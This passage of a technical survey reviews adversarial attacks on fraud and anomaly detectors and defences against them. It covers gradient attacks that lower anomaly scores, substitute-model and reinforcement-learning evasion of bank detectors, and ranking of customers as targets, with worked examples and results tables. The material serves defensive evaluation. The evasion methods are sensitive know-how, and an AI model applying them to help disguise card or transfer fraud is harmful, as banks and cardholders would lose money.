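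For comparison, Kuzina and colleagues quote results for smooth encoders, an earlier method by Cemgil and colleagues that trains the encoder under attack to keep the codes close together. One version classified 92% of Colour MNIST digits correctly with a limit of 0.1 and 87% with a limit of 0.2. Another, apparently trained for the smaller limit, fell from 89% to 2% when the limit doubled. Kuzina and colleagues suspected an error in the original work because its reported reconstruction errors were several times larger than their own. Even if the accuracies are right, the sharp drop is a concern for fraud detection, because an attacker wouldn't know which limit the bank used in training and could exceed it.

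*Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) also uses adversarial training. It fine-tunes a pretrained image VAE on perturbed inputs, with an extra loss term that keeps its codes close to those of the original model. It reports better image quality and greater robustness to perturbation and poisoning attacks. If the same held for payments, a bank could strengthen an existing encoder without rebuilding every model that uses its codes. *Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (2025) improves attacks by restoring weak gradients, which can hide an autoencoder's vulnerabilities from the kind of attack used to test most of these defences.

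## Lowering the anomaly score of a one-class detector, and training against it

An attacker who faces a one-class detector has no target code to match and no other class to imitate, and only needs to move the anomaly score S(x) across the threshold. Nafez, Koochakian and colleagues (2025), in *PatchGuard*, write the PGD step in a form that can move the score either way:

x ← Π( x + y · α · sign(∇ₓ S(x)) )

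The attacker sets the sign y to −1 to lower an anomaly's score so that it passes as normal, or to +1 to raise a normal input's score so that it is flagged.

If a fraud's anomaly score falls below the threshold, the bank misses it and loses the money. Raising the scores of genuine payments does harm less directly, by using up investigators' time. Suppose a detector raises 100 alerts a day, 20 of them frauds, and investigators can read at most 100. If an attack leaves the frauds unchanged but pushes another 400 genuine payments over the threshold, investigators who pick alerts at random will find about 4 frauds instead of 20.

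A thief with a stolen card controls only their own payments. To raise the scores of other people's payments, they would need some influence over genuine records, such as access to a merchant's systems. The attack with y = −1 is therefore probably the main concern for card fraud, but an attacker who can tamper with every sensor in a factory could use both attacks.

### A worked example

Suppose a record has two scaled features, normal data lie on the line x₁ = x₂, and an autoencoder copies each record to the nearest point on that line. Both coordinates of the copy equal (x₁ + x₂)/2, so each coordinate is off by half the difference between the features, and the reconstruction error is

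S(x) = (x₁ − x₂)²/2, with gradient ∇S(x) = (x₁ − x₂, x₂ − x₁)

Let the threshold be 1. The point (3, 1) scores 2, so the detector flags it. The gradient there is (2, −2), so the attack with y = −1 lowers x₁ and raises x₂. Changing each feature by 0.5 gives (2.5, 1.5), which scores 0.5 and passes. A change of 0.293 in each feature would have been enough.

If a mutability mask fixes x₂, lowering x₁ by 0.5 gives (2.5, 1), which scores 1.125 and still raises an alert. The attacker must lower x₁ to 1 + √2, or about 2.414, a change of about 0.586. This is exactly twice the change needed when both features could move.

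Aggregated features can also increase the required change. If x₁ is the amount of a payment and x₂ is the average of nine payments including this one, lowering the amount by c also lowers the average by c/9. The gap then closes by only 8c/9, and the required change grows to 0.659. An evaluation that let the two features move independently would give 0.293, less than half the true figure.

With y = +1, the attack raises the anomaly score instead. A genuine record at (1.5, 1) scores 0.125, and changing each feature by 0.5 moves it to (2, 0.5), which scores 1.125 and raises a false alarm. The gradient is zero for a record exactly on the line, so the attack cannot start there. Evaluators can avoid this by starting PGD from a random nearby point.

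### What the attacker differentiates

For an autoencoder, S(x) = ‖x − x̂‖², and the copy x̂ changes whenever the attacker changes x. An attack should therefore compare the altered record with its own copy, as the detector does. *Adversarially Robust One-class Novelty Detection* (Lo, Oza and Patel, 2021) tested this on handwritten digits using AUROC, the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal input (0.5 is no better than guessing). The correct attack reduced the AUROC of an adversarially trained autoencoder to 0.357. An attack that compared the copy with the original image reduced it only to 0.863, which would have made the detector seem fairly robust.

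For a VAE, the score may be −ELBO(x). With a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance v, this is, up to a constant,

S(x) = E_q[ ‖x − x̂‖² ]/(2v) + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))

The attacker can lower either the reconstruction term or the KL term. If the attacker moves one coordinate of the encoder's mean from 3 to 2 and its standard deviation stays at 1, the KL term falls from 4.5 to 2, so the reconstruction term can rise by 2.5 without increasing the anomaly score. As with deep Bayes, the attacker averages the gradient over several random codes. Lo and colleagues attacked a VAE detector that uses only the reconstruction error. Its AUROC on digits fell from 0.979 to 0.087, while a plain autoencoder's fell from 0.964 to 0.051, so the VAE's probabilistic encoder gave almost no protection.

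A one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel has the score

S(x) = ρ − Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

where the xᵢ are the training records that define the boundary, called support vectors, the weights wᵢ are positive, and ρ is an offset. The detector flags x if S(x) > 0. The downhill direction is

−∇S(x) = 2γ Σᵢ wᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(xᵢ − x)

so the attack pulls the record towards the support vectors, and the nearest ones pull hardest. A signed step ignores the size of the gradient, which means that even a very weak pull is enough. However, if γ = 1 and the record is 11 units from every support vector, each exponential is at most e⁻¹²¹, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD then fails because of rounding, a form of gradient masking that higher precision removes.

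### Detectors that need a different attack

PGD cannot attack an isolation forest directly, because the score is flat between splits. The local outlier factor is harder to classify. It estimates the density around x from the distances to its k nearest neighbours, but replaces each distance with

max( ‖x − o‖, distance from o to its own k-th neighbour )

where o is the neighbour. If the second value is larger for all k neighbours, small movements of x have no effect on the score. Elsewhere the score has a slope, but it can jump when one neighbour replaces another. PGD may therefore make some progress against LOF and then stop, even though a lower score is available nearby.

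Random search does not need the gradient. The attacker makes a small random change, keeps it if the score falls, discards it otherwise, and tries again. A more structured search uses a list of permitted changes. For example, *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) used the URET toolkit, which searches through predefined transformations for an altered input that remains valid. For payments, the transformations could encode the rules a feasible record must obey. Either search can use S as its objective, but it needs many score values, and an outsider may see only whether each payment goes through. The alternative is to run PGD on a smooth substitute model.

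### Copying unfamiliar inputs

In the worked example, the point (100, 100) scores zero, as the payment of 50,000 did in the earlier linear example. Such a detector can miss anomalies even when nobody attacks it, because an anomaly gets a low score if it falls in a region where the model reconstructs inputs accurately.

Nonlinear autoencoders also have this problem. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* tests small networks on artificial two-feature data. Networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, reconstructed some areas well outside the training data almost perfectly. Beyond the edge of the data, no more units switch on or off, so the network behaves like a linear one. Networks with sigmoid units, which level off at extreme inputs, extrapolated less, but when the normal data formed two clusters, an area of low error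 appeared between them.

The same happened with digits. The paper trains an autoencoder with a two-dimensional latent space on the digits 4, 5 and 7, decodes points from across that space and measures the reconstruction error of the resulting images. One image resembled none of the three digits but had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error for any training image was 8.47. With an autoencoder trained on 0 and 1, an image that mixed the two digits had an error of 0.022, compared with at least 1.61 for the training images.

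Whether these regions appeared depended on the digits and the random seed, and they sometimes disappeared after one pass through the training data and returned after the next. A bank that retrains often would need to check each new version. The paper recommends searching the latent space for decoded records with low errors, using PGD if the space has too many dimensions for a grid search. This check needs no fraud labels, but the bank would have to discard any decoded records that could not be real payments.

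Adversarial training is unlikely to remove regions like these, because it trains the detector on inputs within ε of normal records, and (100, 100) may be very far from all of them.

### Projecting before scoring

Goodge, Hooi and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection Under Adversarial Impact*, studied the attack with y = −1. They used sensor data from water-system testbeds, and an adversary tried to disguise periods of deliberate physical attack, the anomalies, as normal operation. One method was the random search described above, and another took repeated signed gradient steps to reduce the reconstruction error. The autoencoder was vulnerable to both, especially the gradient attack.

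Their defence, the approximate projection autoencoder (APAE), starts from an ideal detector. Let M be the set of all records that the autoencoder can produce, and let d(x) be the distance from x to the nearest member of M. By the triangle inequality,

|d(x + δ) − d(x)| ≤ ‖δ‖

An attacker who makes a change of length ε can therefore lower this score by at most ε. An ordinary encoder offers no such guarantee, because it may choose a poor code for a record and a much better one after a tiny change. Goodge and colleagues cannot compute the nearest member of M exactly, so they start from the encoder's code z and improve it by gradient descent before scoring:

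z ← z − α ∇_z ‖x − dec(z)‖²

They also divide each feature's error by a typical error for that feature, such as the median, so that features the autoencoder always reconstructs badly do not dominate the score.

In the worked example, the autoencoder already finds the nearest point on the line, so this defence would change nothing. The point (3, 1) is 1.41 from the line. Changing each feature by 0.5 moves the point 0.71 and reduces its distance from the line by the same amount, so the guarantee holds but the attack still succeeds. APAE can correct an unstable encoder, but it cannot stop an attacker from moving a record closer to normal data. It also leaves (100, 100) with a score of zero.

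The correction also lowers the errors of anomalies, since the nearest member of M is never farther away than the encoder's original copy. It therefore helps only if it lowers the errors of normal records more. Gradient descent may also stop at a code that is not the best one, so the guarantee for the ideal detector does not strictly apply to APAE.

Lo and colleagues later tested APAE on images with a stronger attack, which lowered the scores of anomalies and raised the scores of normal images. On digits, APAE gave almost no protection, raising the AUROC under attack from 0.051 to 0.104, and it lowered the AUROC on clean data from 0.964 to 0.925. Optimising the codes also reduced the number of images the detector could process per second by 78%.

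Lo and colleagues criticised Goodge and colleagues for altering only anomalies. Altering normal examples as well is a harder test, but a thief who can alter only their own payments cannot make that attack. Lo and colleagues' comparison by attack type leaves out APAE, so it does not show how well APAE resists an attacker who only hides anomalies.

### Adversarial training on normal data

A one-class detector has only normal training data, so adversarial training attacks only normal records (y = +1). The attack raises their anomaly scores, and the detector learns to lower them again. It never trains on anomalies altered to look normal.

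ARAE, an adversarially trained autoencoder, alters normal images to move their latent codes as far as possible and trains the encoder to keep those codes stable. It was designed mainly to improve detection, and its original robustness tests altered only normal images. When Lo and colleagues attacked it with full knowledge of the model, its AUROC on digits fell from 0.965 to 0.133. The plain autoencoder fell from 0.964 to 0.051, so ARAE lost no clean accuracy but gained little robustness. One reason may be that its training attack is weak. Moving the latent code of an undefended autoencoder reduced AUROC only to 0.773. Also, as *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* points out, adversarial anomalies can have codes close to those of normal data, and keeping codes stable does not separate them.

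Lo and colleagues proposed PrincipaLS, a defence that restricts the latent code. Their encoder produces a grid of vectors, one for each position in the image. PrincipaLS first replaces each vector with a learned mean plus a multiple of one learned direction, leaving one number per position. It then rebuilds this map of numbers from eight learned maps, so an attacker can affect only eight numbers in the final code. The direction and maps come from normal training data, and the decoder tends to turn every input into something like the normal class. If the normal digit is 8, an altered 3 comes out looking like an 8 and has a large error.

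The model is also trained adversarially on the reconstruction error. The table gives AUROC on digits when each pixel can change by about 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Autoencoder | Clean | Only normal images altered | Only anomalies altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.964 | 0.167 | 0.939 | 0.051 |
| Adversarial training | 0.961 | 0.745 | 0.753 | 0.357 |
| PrincipaLS with adversarial training | 0.973 | 0.905 | 0.881 | 0.706 |

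PrincipaLS does best in the last column, which is the paper's main result. The undefended autoencoder does best in the column for altered anomalies, which is more relevant to a card thief. Ordinary adversarial training makes these anomalies harder to detect, reducing AUROC from 0.939 to 0.753. Lo and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to attacked normal images. A network that learns to rebuild altered inputs well may also become better at rebuilding anomalies.

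On small pictures of clothes, PrincipaLS scored 0.781 against hidden anomalies and the undefended autoencoder scored 0.788. On CIFAR-10 photographs, PrincipaLS scored higher, at 0.407 to 0.332, but neither model was much better than guessing even on clean photographs. These results show that PrincipaLS can prevent false alarms, but they give much less reason to expect it to help a bank catch disguised fraud.

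Raising a low anomaly score is also easier than lowering a high one. Changes of 0.1 per pixel can multiply a normal digit's low score several times over, but they remove only part of a foreign digit's high score. This helps explain why the undefended autoencoder resists the attack on anomalies so well. This resistance could disappear if the attacker can make large changes, as a thief usually can.

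The attacks on PrincipaLS accounted for the defence by passing the gradient through both of its steps. Lo and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks. One was designed to make the correction ineffective by choosing inputs whose codes it would barely change, and the other pushed the corrected code away from that of the original image. Neither was stronger than the attack on reconstruction error alone. This is useful evidence for the defence, but it does not rule out a stronger attack.

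Lo and colleagues report that altered images moved the PrincipaLS code about a thousand times less than the codes of other defences. That comparison alone is weak evidence of robustness, because a model that shrinks all its codes would show the same effect. On clean images, PrincipaLS improved AUROC slightly for digits, clothes and CIFAR-10, but reduced it from 0.667 to 0.638 for photographs of industrial defects.

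### Training on artificial anomalies

PrincipaLS also did poorly under attack on MVTec AD, the collection of defect photographs. Lo and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.243 with a pixel limit of 2/255. Nafez and colleagues measured 0.106 with a limit of 8/255 and 1,000 PGD steps.

PatchGuard, the method Nafez and colleagues propose, makes artificial anomalies to supply the class missing from the training data. It finds part of the object in a normal photograph and distorts a small rectangle there. Adversarial training on both normal and distorted images then teaches the model to keep scores low for normal images and high for disguised anomalies. Nafez and colleagues argue that the artificial anomalies should closely resemble normal data, because the detector has to learn where the boundary between normal and anomalous lies.

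PatchGuard divides an image into patches and uses attention to combine information from different patches. An extra training loss encourages each patch to draw on many others. The experiments support this loss better than the mathematical argument does. The argument is not very strong because it gives an upper bound on the change an attacker needs, and a guarantee of robustness would require a lower bound.

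On MVTec AD, PatchGuard's AUROC was 0.881 on clean images and 0.711 under attack. The best undefended detectors scored about 0.99 on clean images and less than 0.14 under attack. PatchGuard was therefore much more robust, but its AUROC on clean images was about 11 points lower. The attacker had full access to the score and altered both normal and anomalous images. Nafez and colleagues also used other strong, standard attacks, but none targeted a particular weakness in PatchGuard.

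A bank could create artificial anomalies by changing the amounts or times of genuine payments, or it could use its confirmed frauds. Either choice gives up part of the appeal of one-class training, because the detector's robustness depends on how well those examples represent future fraud. A distorted rectangle can plausibly stand in for a scratch on a metal surface, but it is less clear what a typical unseen fraud looks like, especially if the thief chooses payments that resemble the cardholder's own.

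### A robustness argument for tabular data

Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching*, designed a detector for tables of records, which are closer to payment data than images are. Flow matching trains a network to predict the direction in which data should move to turn one distribution into another. Their detector, TCCM, simplifies this by moving every normal record x towards the origin. The network f also receives a time t, fixed at 1 when the detector scores a record, and learns to output −x. The score is

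S(x) = ‖f(x) + x‖

which should be close to zero for normal records and larger for others. If f has the Lipschitz constant L, then for any change δ,

|S(x + δ) − S(x)| ≤ (L + 1)‖δ‖

This bound applies to every attack, including those designed with knowledge of the detector, but its strength depends on L. For normal records f(x) must be close to −x, so L can hardly be much less than 1. In the worked example, let f(x) be minus the nearest point on the line. Then L = 1 and the point (3, 1) scores 1.41. This score is the distance rather than its square, but the equivalent threshold is still 1 because the square root of 1 is 1. The bound guarantees an alert for changes shorter than 0.207, while the shortest change that avoids an alert has length 0.414. If L were 20, the guaranteed length would fall to about 0.02.

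The same argument applies to an ordinary autoencoder, with the copy x̂ in place of −f(x). TCCM's network necessarily has a finite L, but nothing in its basic training keeps L small. The TCCM paper suggests penalties and weight limits that could control it. Barrett and colleagues instead fix such constants before training their certified VAEs.

The main experiments compare TCCM with 44 other detectors on unaltered records from 47 data sets. TCCM had the best average rank, at 5.8 for PR-AUC and 5.7 for AUROC. Its standard training includes no defence that would reduce accuracy on unaltered records, but a version that enforces a small L might rank lower. TCCM scored a data set of 299,285 records in 1.5 seconds, whereas its closest competitor in accuracy took more than 13 hours, so TCCM would be fast enough for a payment system.

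### Time series and detectors used as filters

Hojjati and Armanfard (2026), in *ARTA*, train a detector for readings from several sensors over time. A second network, the generator, produces a mask M with a value between 0 and 1 for each time step, and alters the readings as follows:

X̃ = M ⊙ X + (1 − M) ⊙ B

B is each sensor's average within the window. The generator is trained to raise the anomaly score of normal readings, and the detector, a sequence autoencoder, is trained to keep it low. A penalty on the sum of M is meant to keep the alterations short and local. But as the formula is written, M = 1 leaves a reading unchanged and M = 0 replaces it, so the generator can keep the sum small while replacing most of the window.

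Their theory has a related limitation. It shows that if the score changes by at most L times the total change in its input, noise of size ε can change the score of a masked input by at most L · ε · ΣM, with the number of sensors absorbed into L. But the detector receives the full readings at test time, so M = 1 everywhere, and the bound for a window of 100 steps is 100Lε, however sparse the masks were during training.

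The robustness tests add random noise to the readings, including sudden extreme values and noise that drifts over time. ARTA's accuracy falls more slowly than that of the three detectors it was compared with. Neither the tests nor the generator used in training searches for changes that would lower an anomaly's score. The results are relevant to faulty sensors, but they do not show that ARTA would catch disguised fraud.

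Training against the generator improved accuracy on clean data. Hojjati and Armanfard measured this with VUS-PR, a version of PR-AUC that tolerates small errors in the timing of an anomaly. On one set of heart recordings, VUS-PR was 0.48 with the generator and 0.11 without it. ARTA did best or tied for best on seven of ten data sets.

In *ROAST*, the detector filters the inputs to another model, which predicts a patient's blood sugar, risk of death or risk of sepsis. Elnawawy and colleagues first simulate attacks on that model and identify the patients whose predictions change least. They then train the detector on those patients' normal readings and on attacked versions of the same readings. The attacked readings are not labelled as attacks, and they widen the range of inputs that the detector accepts.

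Elnawawy and colleagues report that their approach increased recall, the share of attacks caught, by an average of 16.2% against black-box attacks and 3.93% against white-box attacks, compared with training on all patients. In the main tests, which included a one-class SVM, precision fell only for a nearest-neighbour detector. A bank that copied this approach would train on its steadiest customers, which might produce more false alarms for people whose legitimate spending is irregular.

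The attacks in these experiments are white-box only with respect to the prediction model. The attacker does not know that the detector exists, so does not try to lower its score, S(x). An adaptive attacker would add S(x) to the objective and look for readings that both mislead the prediction model and pass the detector, much as the attacks on deep Bayes fooled its classifier and detector together.

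## Evading fraud detectors without access to the model

PGD needs the detector's parameters, which a bank keeps private. An outsider can instead train a substitute model on similar data, or submit payments and learn from which ones the bank accepts. Most published tests of these two approaches are on ordinary supervised classifiers. The main exception is *FRAUDability* (Doytshman, Momiyama and colleagues, 2023), which attacks one-class detectors.

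### Substitute models against a bank's detectors

Carminati, Santini and colleagues (2020), in *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, tested substitute models on online transfers from a large banking group. One data set held 548,833 transfers from 2012 and 2013, and the other 470,801 from late 2014 and early 2015. Both contained only genuine transfers, so the researchers worked with bank staff to add synthetic frauds modelled on known schemes, at a rate of about 1%.

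The attacks targeted six detectors trained on the later data. Four were supervised classifiers: a random forest, XGBoost (also an ensemble of decision trees), a neural network and logistic regression. The fifth was a hybrid, in which an autoencoder's anomaly scores help analysts choose transfers to label, and a random forest learns from the labels. The sixth, BankSealer, was the system the bank used. None of the six was a generative classifier, and BankSealer was the closest to a one-class detector because it builds statistical profiles of each customer's past behaviour and ranks new transfers by risk.

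The substitute was a random forest in most of the tests. The simulated attacker proposes a transfer, computes its features from the victim's history and runs the substitute on them. The attacker sends the bank only the transfers that the substitute classifies as genuine. This search requires no gradient, and it always produces feasible records because it starts from raw transfers. The attacker controls the amount and the time, but needs about a month of the victim's past transfers. Carminati and colleagues assume that malware or phishing has exposed these.

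The table shows results for black-box attacks, in which the attacker had only the older data set and did not know the bank's features or algorithm. The ranges cover three patterns of theft, from many smaller transfers to a few large ones. The bank flagged the 1% of transfers with the highest scores, roughly as many as its staff could inspect.

| Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Attack transfers missed | Victims with at least one alert |
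|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 4% | 60–63% | 68–93% |
| Neural network | 13% | 85–89% | 22–44% |
| XGBoost | 6% | 80–87% | 26–69% |
| Logistic regression | 54% | 98–100% | 0–5% |
| Hybrid | 10% | 54–84% | 36–100% |
| BankSealer | 89% | 75–95% | 6–26% |

Carminati and colleagues summarise their results as evasion rates of 60% to 100%, but the hybrid missed only 54% of attack transfers in one black-box test, and 45% in another where the attacker had the bank's own training data. BankSealer's figures are weak evidence of the attack's effect, because it already missed 89% of ordinary synthetic frauds on the settings the bank's analysts had chosen, which the researchers left unchanged. The attack raised the random forest's miss rate far more, from 4% of frauds to about 60%.

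Even so, the random forest usually caught the attacker eventually. In the pattern with the smallest transfers, about 12 per victim passed the substitute and went to the bank, and each had a 63% chance of escaping detection. If each transfer's outcome were independent of the others, only 0.4% of victims would have had no alert (0.63¹²). The actual figure was 7%, so the missed transfers were probably concentrated among certain customers.

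Partial knowledge of the system helped the attacker only slightly. The neural network missed 85% to 89% of transfers in the black-box tests, and 85% to 93% when the attacker knew how the bank computed its features. With full knowledge, the attacker could use the bank's own model as the substitute, and none of the transfers sent to the bank raised an alert.

An attacker with full knowledge of the detector has to drop every planned transfer that it would flag. Only 31% to 39% of planned transfers passed the random forest, compared with at least 97% for logistic regression. In the pattern with a few large transfers, the fully informed attacker took €7.7 million from accounts protected by the random forest. The black-box attacker took €8.1 million, because it submitted more transfers, although some were caught. Ranking the two attacks by evasion rate alone would put the fully informed attacker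 first.

Both data sets came from the same bank, so the experiments do not show how well a substitute model trained on one bank's customers would work against another bank's detector. Carminati and colleagues also point out that banks guard such data closely, and that an attacker who faced the random forest would run a high risk of being caught.

### How one payment changes the next score

Aggregated features make these attacks harder to plan because each accepted payment enters the customer's history. Suppose a customer has made 10 payments averaging €50 in the past 30 days. The detector uses the 30-day count, the 30-day sum and the distance between the payment and the 30-day mean, all including the current payment. The table shows what happens if a thief makes two payments of €200 and the customer then spends €50.

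| Payment | Count | Sum | Mean | Distance from mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First theft, €200 | 11 | €700 | €63.64 | €136.36 |
| Second theft, €200 | 12 | €900 | €75.00 | €125.00 |
| Customer's own payment, €50 | 13 | €950 | €73.08 | €23.08 |

The second theft is closer to the mean than the first, which may lower its score, but its higher count and sum may raise it. Without the thefts, the customer's own payment would have matched the mean exactly, but now it may raise a false alarm. A substitute model can predict these effects only if the attacker knows the customer's history. A robustness test has to recompute the features after every accepted payment. If the bank also retrains on accepted payments, the thefts can change the model itself, which is a form of poisoning.

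A gradient attack that treats aggregated features as separate inputs can produce an impossible record, such as one with a count of 11, a sum of €700 and a mean of €50. Carminati and colleagues tested such attacks anyway, assuming that an insider could write aggregated records directly into the bank's system. Two of the three attacks evaded a neural network at least 98% of the time, but only 16% of the altered frauds also evaded a random forest trained on the same data. The third attack evaded the network 12% of the time and the forest 9%.

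Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Foe for Fraud*, report much better transfer to a random forest. They attacked two ordinary supervised classifiers, using the same European card payments as Giusti and colleagues. With full access to a logistic regression, they used FGSM to alter the frauds it had caught, changing each feature by at most 2.2. Recall fell from 92% to 56%. They then gave 36 successful examples to a random forest, and 34 (94%) fooled it too. With so few examples, a 95% confidence interval for the transfer rate runs from about 82% to 98%.

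A thief could not produce the altered records. All but two of the features in this data set are principal components, which are mixtures of the original features that the publisher used to protect confidentiality, and a thief cannot set them separately. In the example from Fok and colleagues, the attack changed the amount from 19.73 to 17.53 and the time by 2.2 seconds. It also changed each of the 28 components by 2.2, which often reversed its sign. These large changes probably explain much of the high transfer rate.

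Recall also stayed at 56% for all limits above 2.2, which suggests a problem with the attack. FGSM lowers logistic regression's linear score by ε · Σ|wᵢ|, where the wᵢ are the model's weights. As the limit ε grows, every fraud should eventually cross the threshold and recall should fall to zero. Something in the experiment, such as a cap on feature values, probably limited the attack, so the plateau is not evidence of robustness.

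### An autoencoder as a substitute for one-class detectors

Doytshman and colleagues used purchases made on an e-commerce platform between 2010 and 2012. The full data set contains 3,219,985 purchases by 556,256 customers, but the experiments used only the 6,405 customers with at least 30 purchases, who made about 208,000 purchases in total. The data had no fraud labels, so the researchers inserted artificial frauds.

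The attacker's substitute model was an autoencoder built from LSTM (long short-term memory) layers, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry information forward. It compressed and rebuilt windows of ten consecutive purchases, and its anomaly score was the reconstruction error. The main target was a one-class SVM with a Gaussian kernel. Further tests used the local outlier factor (LOF) with 20 neighbours, and a VAE. The attacker knew the features and the general type of algorithm, could see the victims' past purchases, and trained the substitute on different customers of the same platform.

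A fraudulent purchase appears in up to ten overlapping windows. For each window, the attack uses gradient descent to lower the substitute's reconstruction error, changing only the purchase's amount, time and item category. This gives up to ten slightly different versions of the purchase, which the attack averages into one. It repeats the process with several step sizes, then keeps either the version with the largest amount or the one that the substitute detects latest. A fraud counts as undetected only if the detector flags none of the windows that contain it.

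Averaging makes sense for amounts, but the average of category 11 and category 13 is category 12, which may be unrelated to either. The published algorithm has no step to correct this, so some of the purchases may not have been feasible.

Doytshman and colleagues also ranked customers by how much an attacker could expect to steal from them. The next table shows the one-class SVM results for 100 top-ranked customers and for customers chosen at random. The attacker had data on 1,921 customers, and each figure for the top-ranked customers is the best from four versions of the ranking model.

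| How the attacker chose the purchase | Undetected, random customers | Undetected, ranked customers | Money, random customers | Money, ranked customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random values | 24.3% | 38.4% | €215 | €574 |
| Forecast of the customer's next amount | 36.0% | 58.2% | €245 | €542 |
| Gradient attack, latest detection | 92.8% | 98.9% | €2,532 | €3,196 |
| Gradient attack, largest amount | 87.4% | 91.7% | €2,747 | €3,602 |

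Doytshman and colleagues highlight rates of 92% to 98%, which come from the gradient attack designed to delay detection. With random customers, this attack raised the share of undetected frauds from 24.3% to 92.8%, even though the substitute was an autoencoder and the target was an SVM. This is the most direct evidence that attacks can transfer between different types of one-class detector on real purchases.

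The results omit the detector's false-alarm rate, so the 92.8% figure could apply to a strict detector or a lenient one. The detector caught about three quarters of the random frauds, but it may also have flagged many genuine purchases.

The euro figures are sums over separate trials, not the amount a thief would take from one account. In the published procedure, the researchers insert one fraud at each possible position in a customer's history, test each insertion separately, and add up the amounts that evade detection. With about 32 purchases per customer and windows of ten, this makes about 22 trials per customer. Because each trial is separate, no fraud affects the features of the next.

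### Three figures for the same gain

Doytshman and colleagues state in their abstract that choosing customers raises the attacker's profit by 54%, but they give increases of 166% and 30% in the introduction. Both figures in the introduction are for the one-class SVM and an attacker with data on 1,921 customers. Profit rose from €215 to €574 for purchases with random values (166%), and from €2,747 to €3,602 for the gradient attack that seeks the largest amount (30% in the introduction, 31% in the results). The 166% increase is a gain of only €359, compared with €855 for the gradient attack.

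The paper does not show the calculation behind the 54%. The closest match is a rise from €2,747 to €4,255, or just under 55%, for the same gradient attack with a ranking model based on about 6,400 customers. Elsewhere, the paper assumes that only the defender would have that much data. If the 54% comes from this comparison, it overstates what an outsider could gain.

In tests on the other two detectors, using a ranking model based on about 6,400 customers to choose targets raised the undetected share of frauds with random values from 23.4% to 41.6% for LOF and from 26.8% to 44.8% for the VAE. But the published undetected rates for gradient attacks on random customers are identical to two decimal places for all three detectors, and the VAE's euro figures for gradient attacks all match those of the one-class SVM. Three different detectors are unlikely to produce the same numbers, so these tables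 may contain a copying error, and the study is weak evidence about how well gradient attacks transfer to a VAE.

### Why some customers are harder to protect

To build the ranking, Doytshman and colleagues simulated frauds against each monitored customer and recorded how much money got past the substitute detector. They then trained a regression model to predict that amount from a customer profile containing the mean, median, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of each feature. The model can rank new customers without further simulations.

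High scores correlated with the average amount, the variance of the amounts and the average time between purchases. This makes sense for one-class detectors. If a customer's purchases average €25 with a standard deviation of €5, a €200 fraud is 35 standard deviations from the mean. For a customer with an average of €150 and a standard deviation of €120, the same fraud is less than half a standard deviation away. A detector that accepts the second customer's genuine purchases will probably accept the fraud too.

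A defender can build a better ranking than an attacker, because it has the real detector and every customer's data. Simulating the attack on every customer in the study took about 20 hours, while the trained ranking model scored them in about two seconds. Doytshman and colleagues estimate that simulating the attack on eBay's 182 million users would take 65 years on the same hardware.

They suggest that a platform could give the highest-ranked customers extra authentication, human review or a lower alert threshold. They tested the ranking only as a tool for attackers and did not measure how well these defenses work. A lower threshold would produce more false alarms for the customers whose genuine spending is most irregular. Extra authentication seems more promising because it can stop fraud even when the anomaly score is low.

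The ranking is probably more useful against ordinary fraud than against gradient attacks. Against the one-class SVM, 92.8% of the late-detection attack's purchases passed even when the researchers picked customers at random, and choosing them deliberately added only six percentage points. A platform that protected only its highest-ranked customers would leave everyone else exposed to that attack.

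### Learning from accepted and refused payments

A thief who has only stolen card details lacks the data to train a substitute. Lunghi and colleagues designed FRAUD-RLA for this case. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually favours the actions that earn more. It keeps their division of a payment into features that the attacker controls (x_c), knows (x_k) or cannot see (x_u). If f = 1 means that the bank refuses the payment, the aim over T attempts is to maximise

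Σₜ [1 − f(x_c, x_k, x_u)]

Every accepted payment therefore earns a reward of 1 and every refused payment earns 0.

This is a one-step decision problem because each payment is a complete episode, after which the attacker receives a new x_k and x_u. It is partially observed because the reward depends on x_u, which the attacker cannot see. Suppose half of all cards have a busy history and half a quiet one. Choice A gets past the detector on 95% of busy cards and 35% of quiet ones, while choice B does so on 70% of both. An attacker who cannot see the history should choose B, which succeeds 70% of the time, compared with 65% for A. An attacker who can see it could use A on busy cards and B on quiet ones, and succeed 82.5% of the time. Keeping the history secret therefore lowers the attacker's success rate, even if the attacker can learn from every decision.

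FRAUD-RLA's neural network takes x_k and outputs the mean and covariance of a Gaussian, and the attack draws x_c from that Gaussian. The covariance lets the network learn which values work in combination, such as larger amounts at certain times of day. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, updates the network after feedback and limits how much each update can change its behaviour.

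Lunghi and colleagues tested two supervised classifiers, a random forest and a neural network. They paired each with a rule that rejects any payment with a feature value among the most extreme 10% in the training data. They used data from the Fraud Detection Handbook's payment simulator, the European card payments that Fok and colleagues also used, and artificial clusters of points at three levels of difficulty.

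The baseline for FRAUD-RLA is a mimicry attack, which fits a simple distribution to genuine payments and draws the controllable features from it. Mimicry needs a sample of genuine payments, whereas FRAUD-RLA needs no data in advance. The table below covers settings that leave the attacker little control. In the simulator, all customer and terminal histories are hidden. In the other data, a random quarter of the features are fixed but known, and half are unknown.

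| Data | Detector | Ordinary frauds missed | Mimicry success | FRAUD-RLA success over 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated payments | Random forest | 18% | 26% | 28% |
| Simulated payments | Neural network | 19% | 33% | 97% |
| European card payments | Random forest | 9% | 34% | 64% |
| European card payments | Neural network | 10% | 26% | 96% |
| Clusters, easiest | Random forest | 0% | 3% | 3% |
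| Clusters, easiest | Neural network | 0% | 2% | 96% |
| Clusters, hardest | Random forest | 26% | 37% | 61% |
| Clusters, hardest | Neural network | 17% | 33% | 87% |

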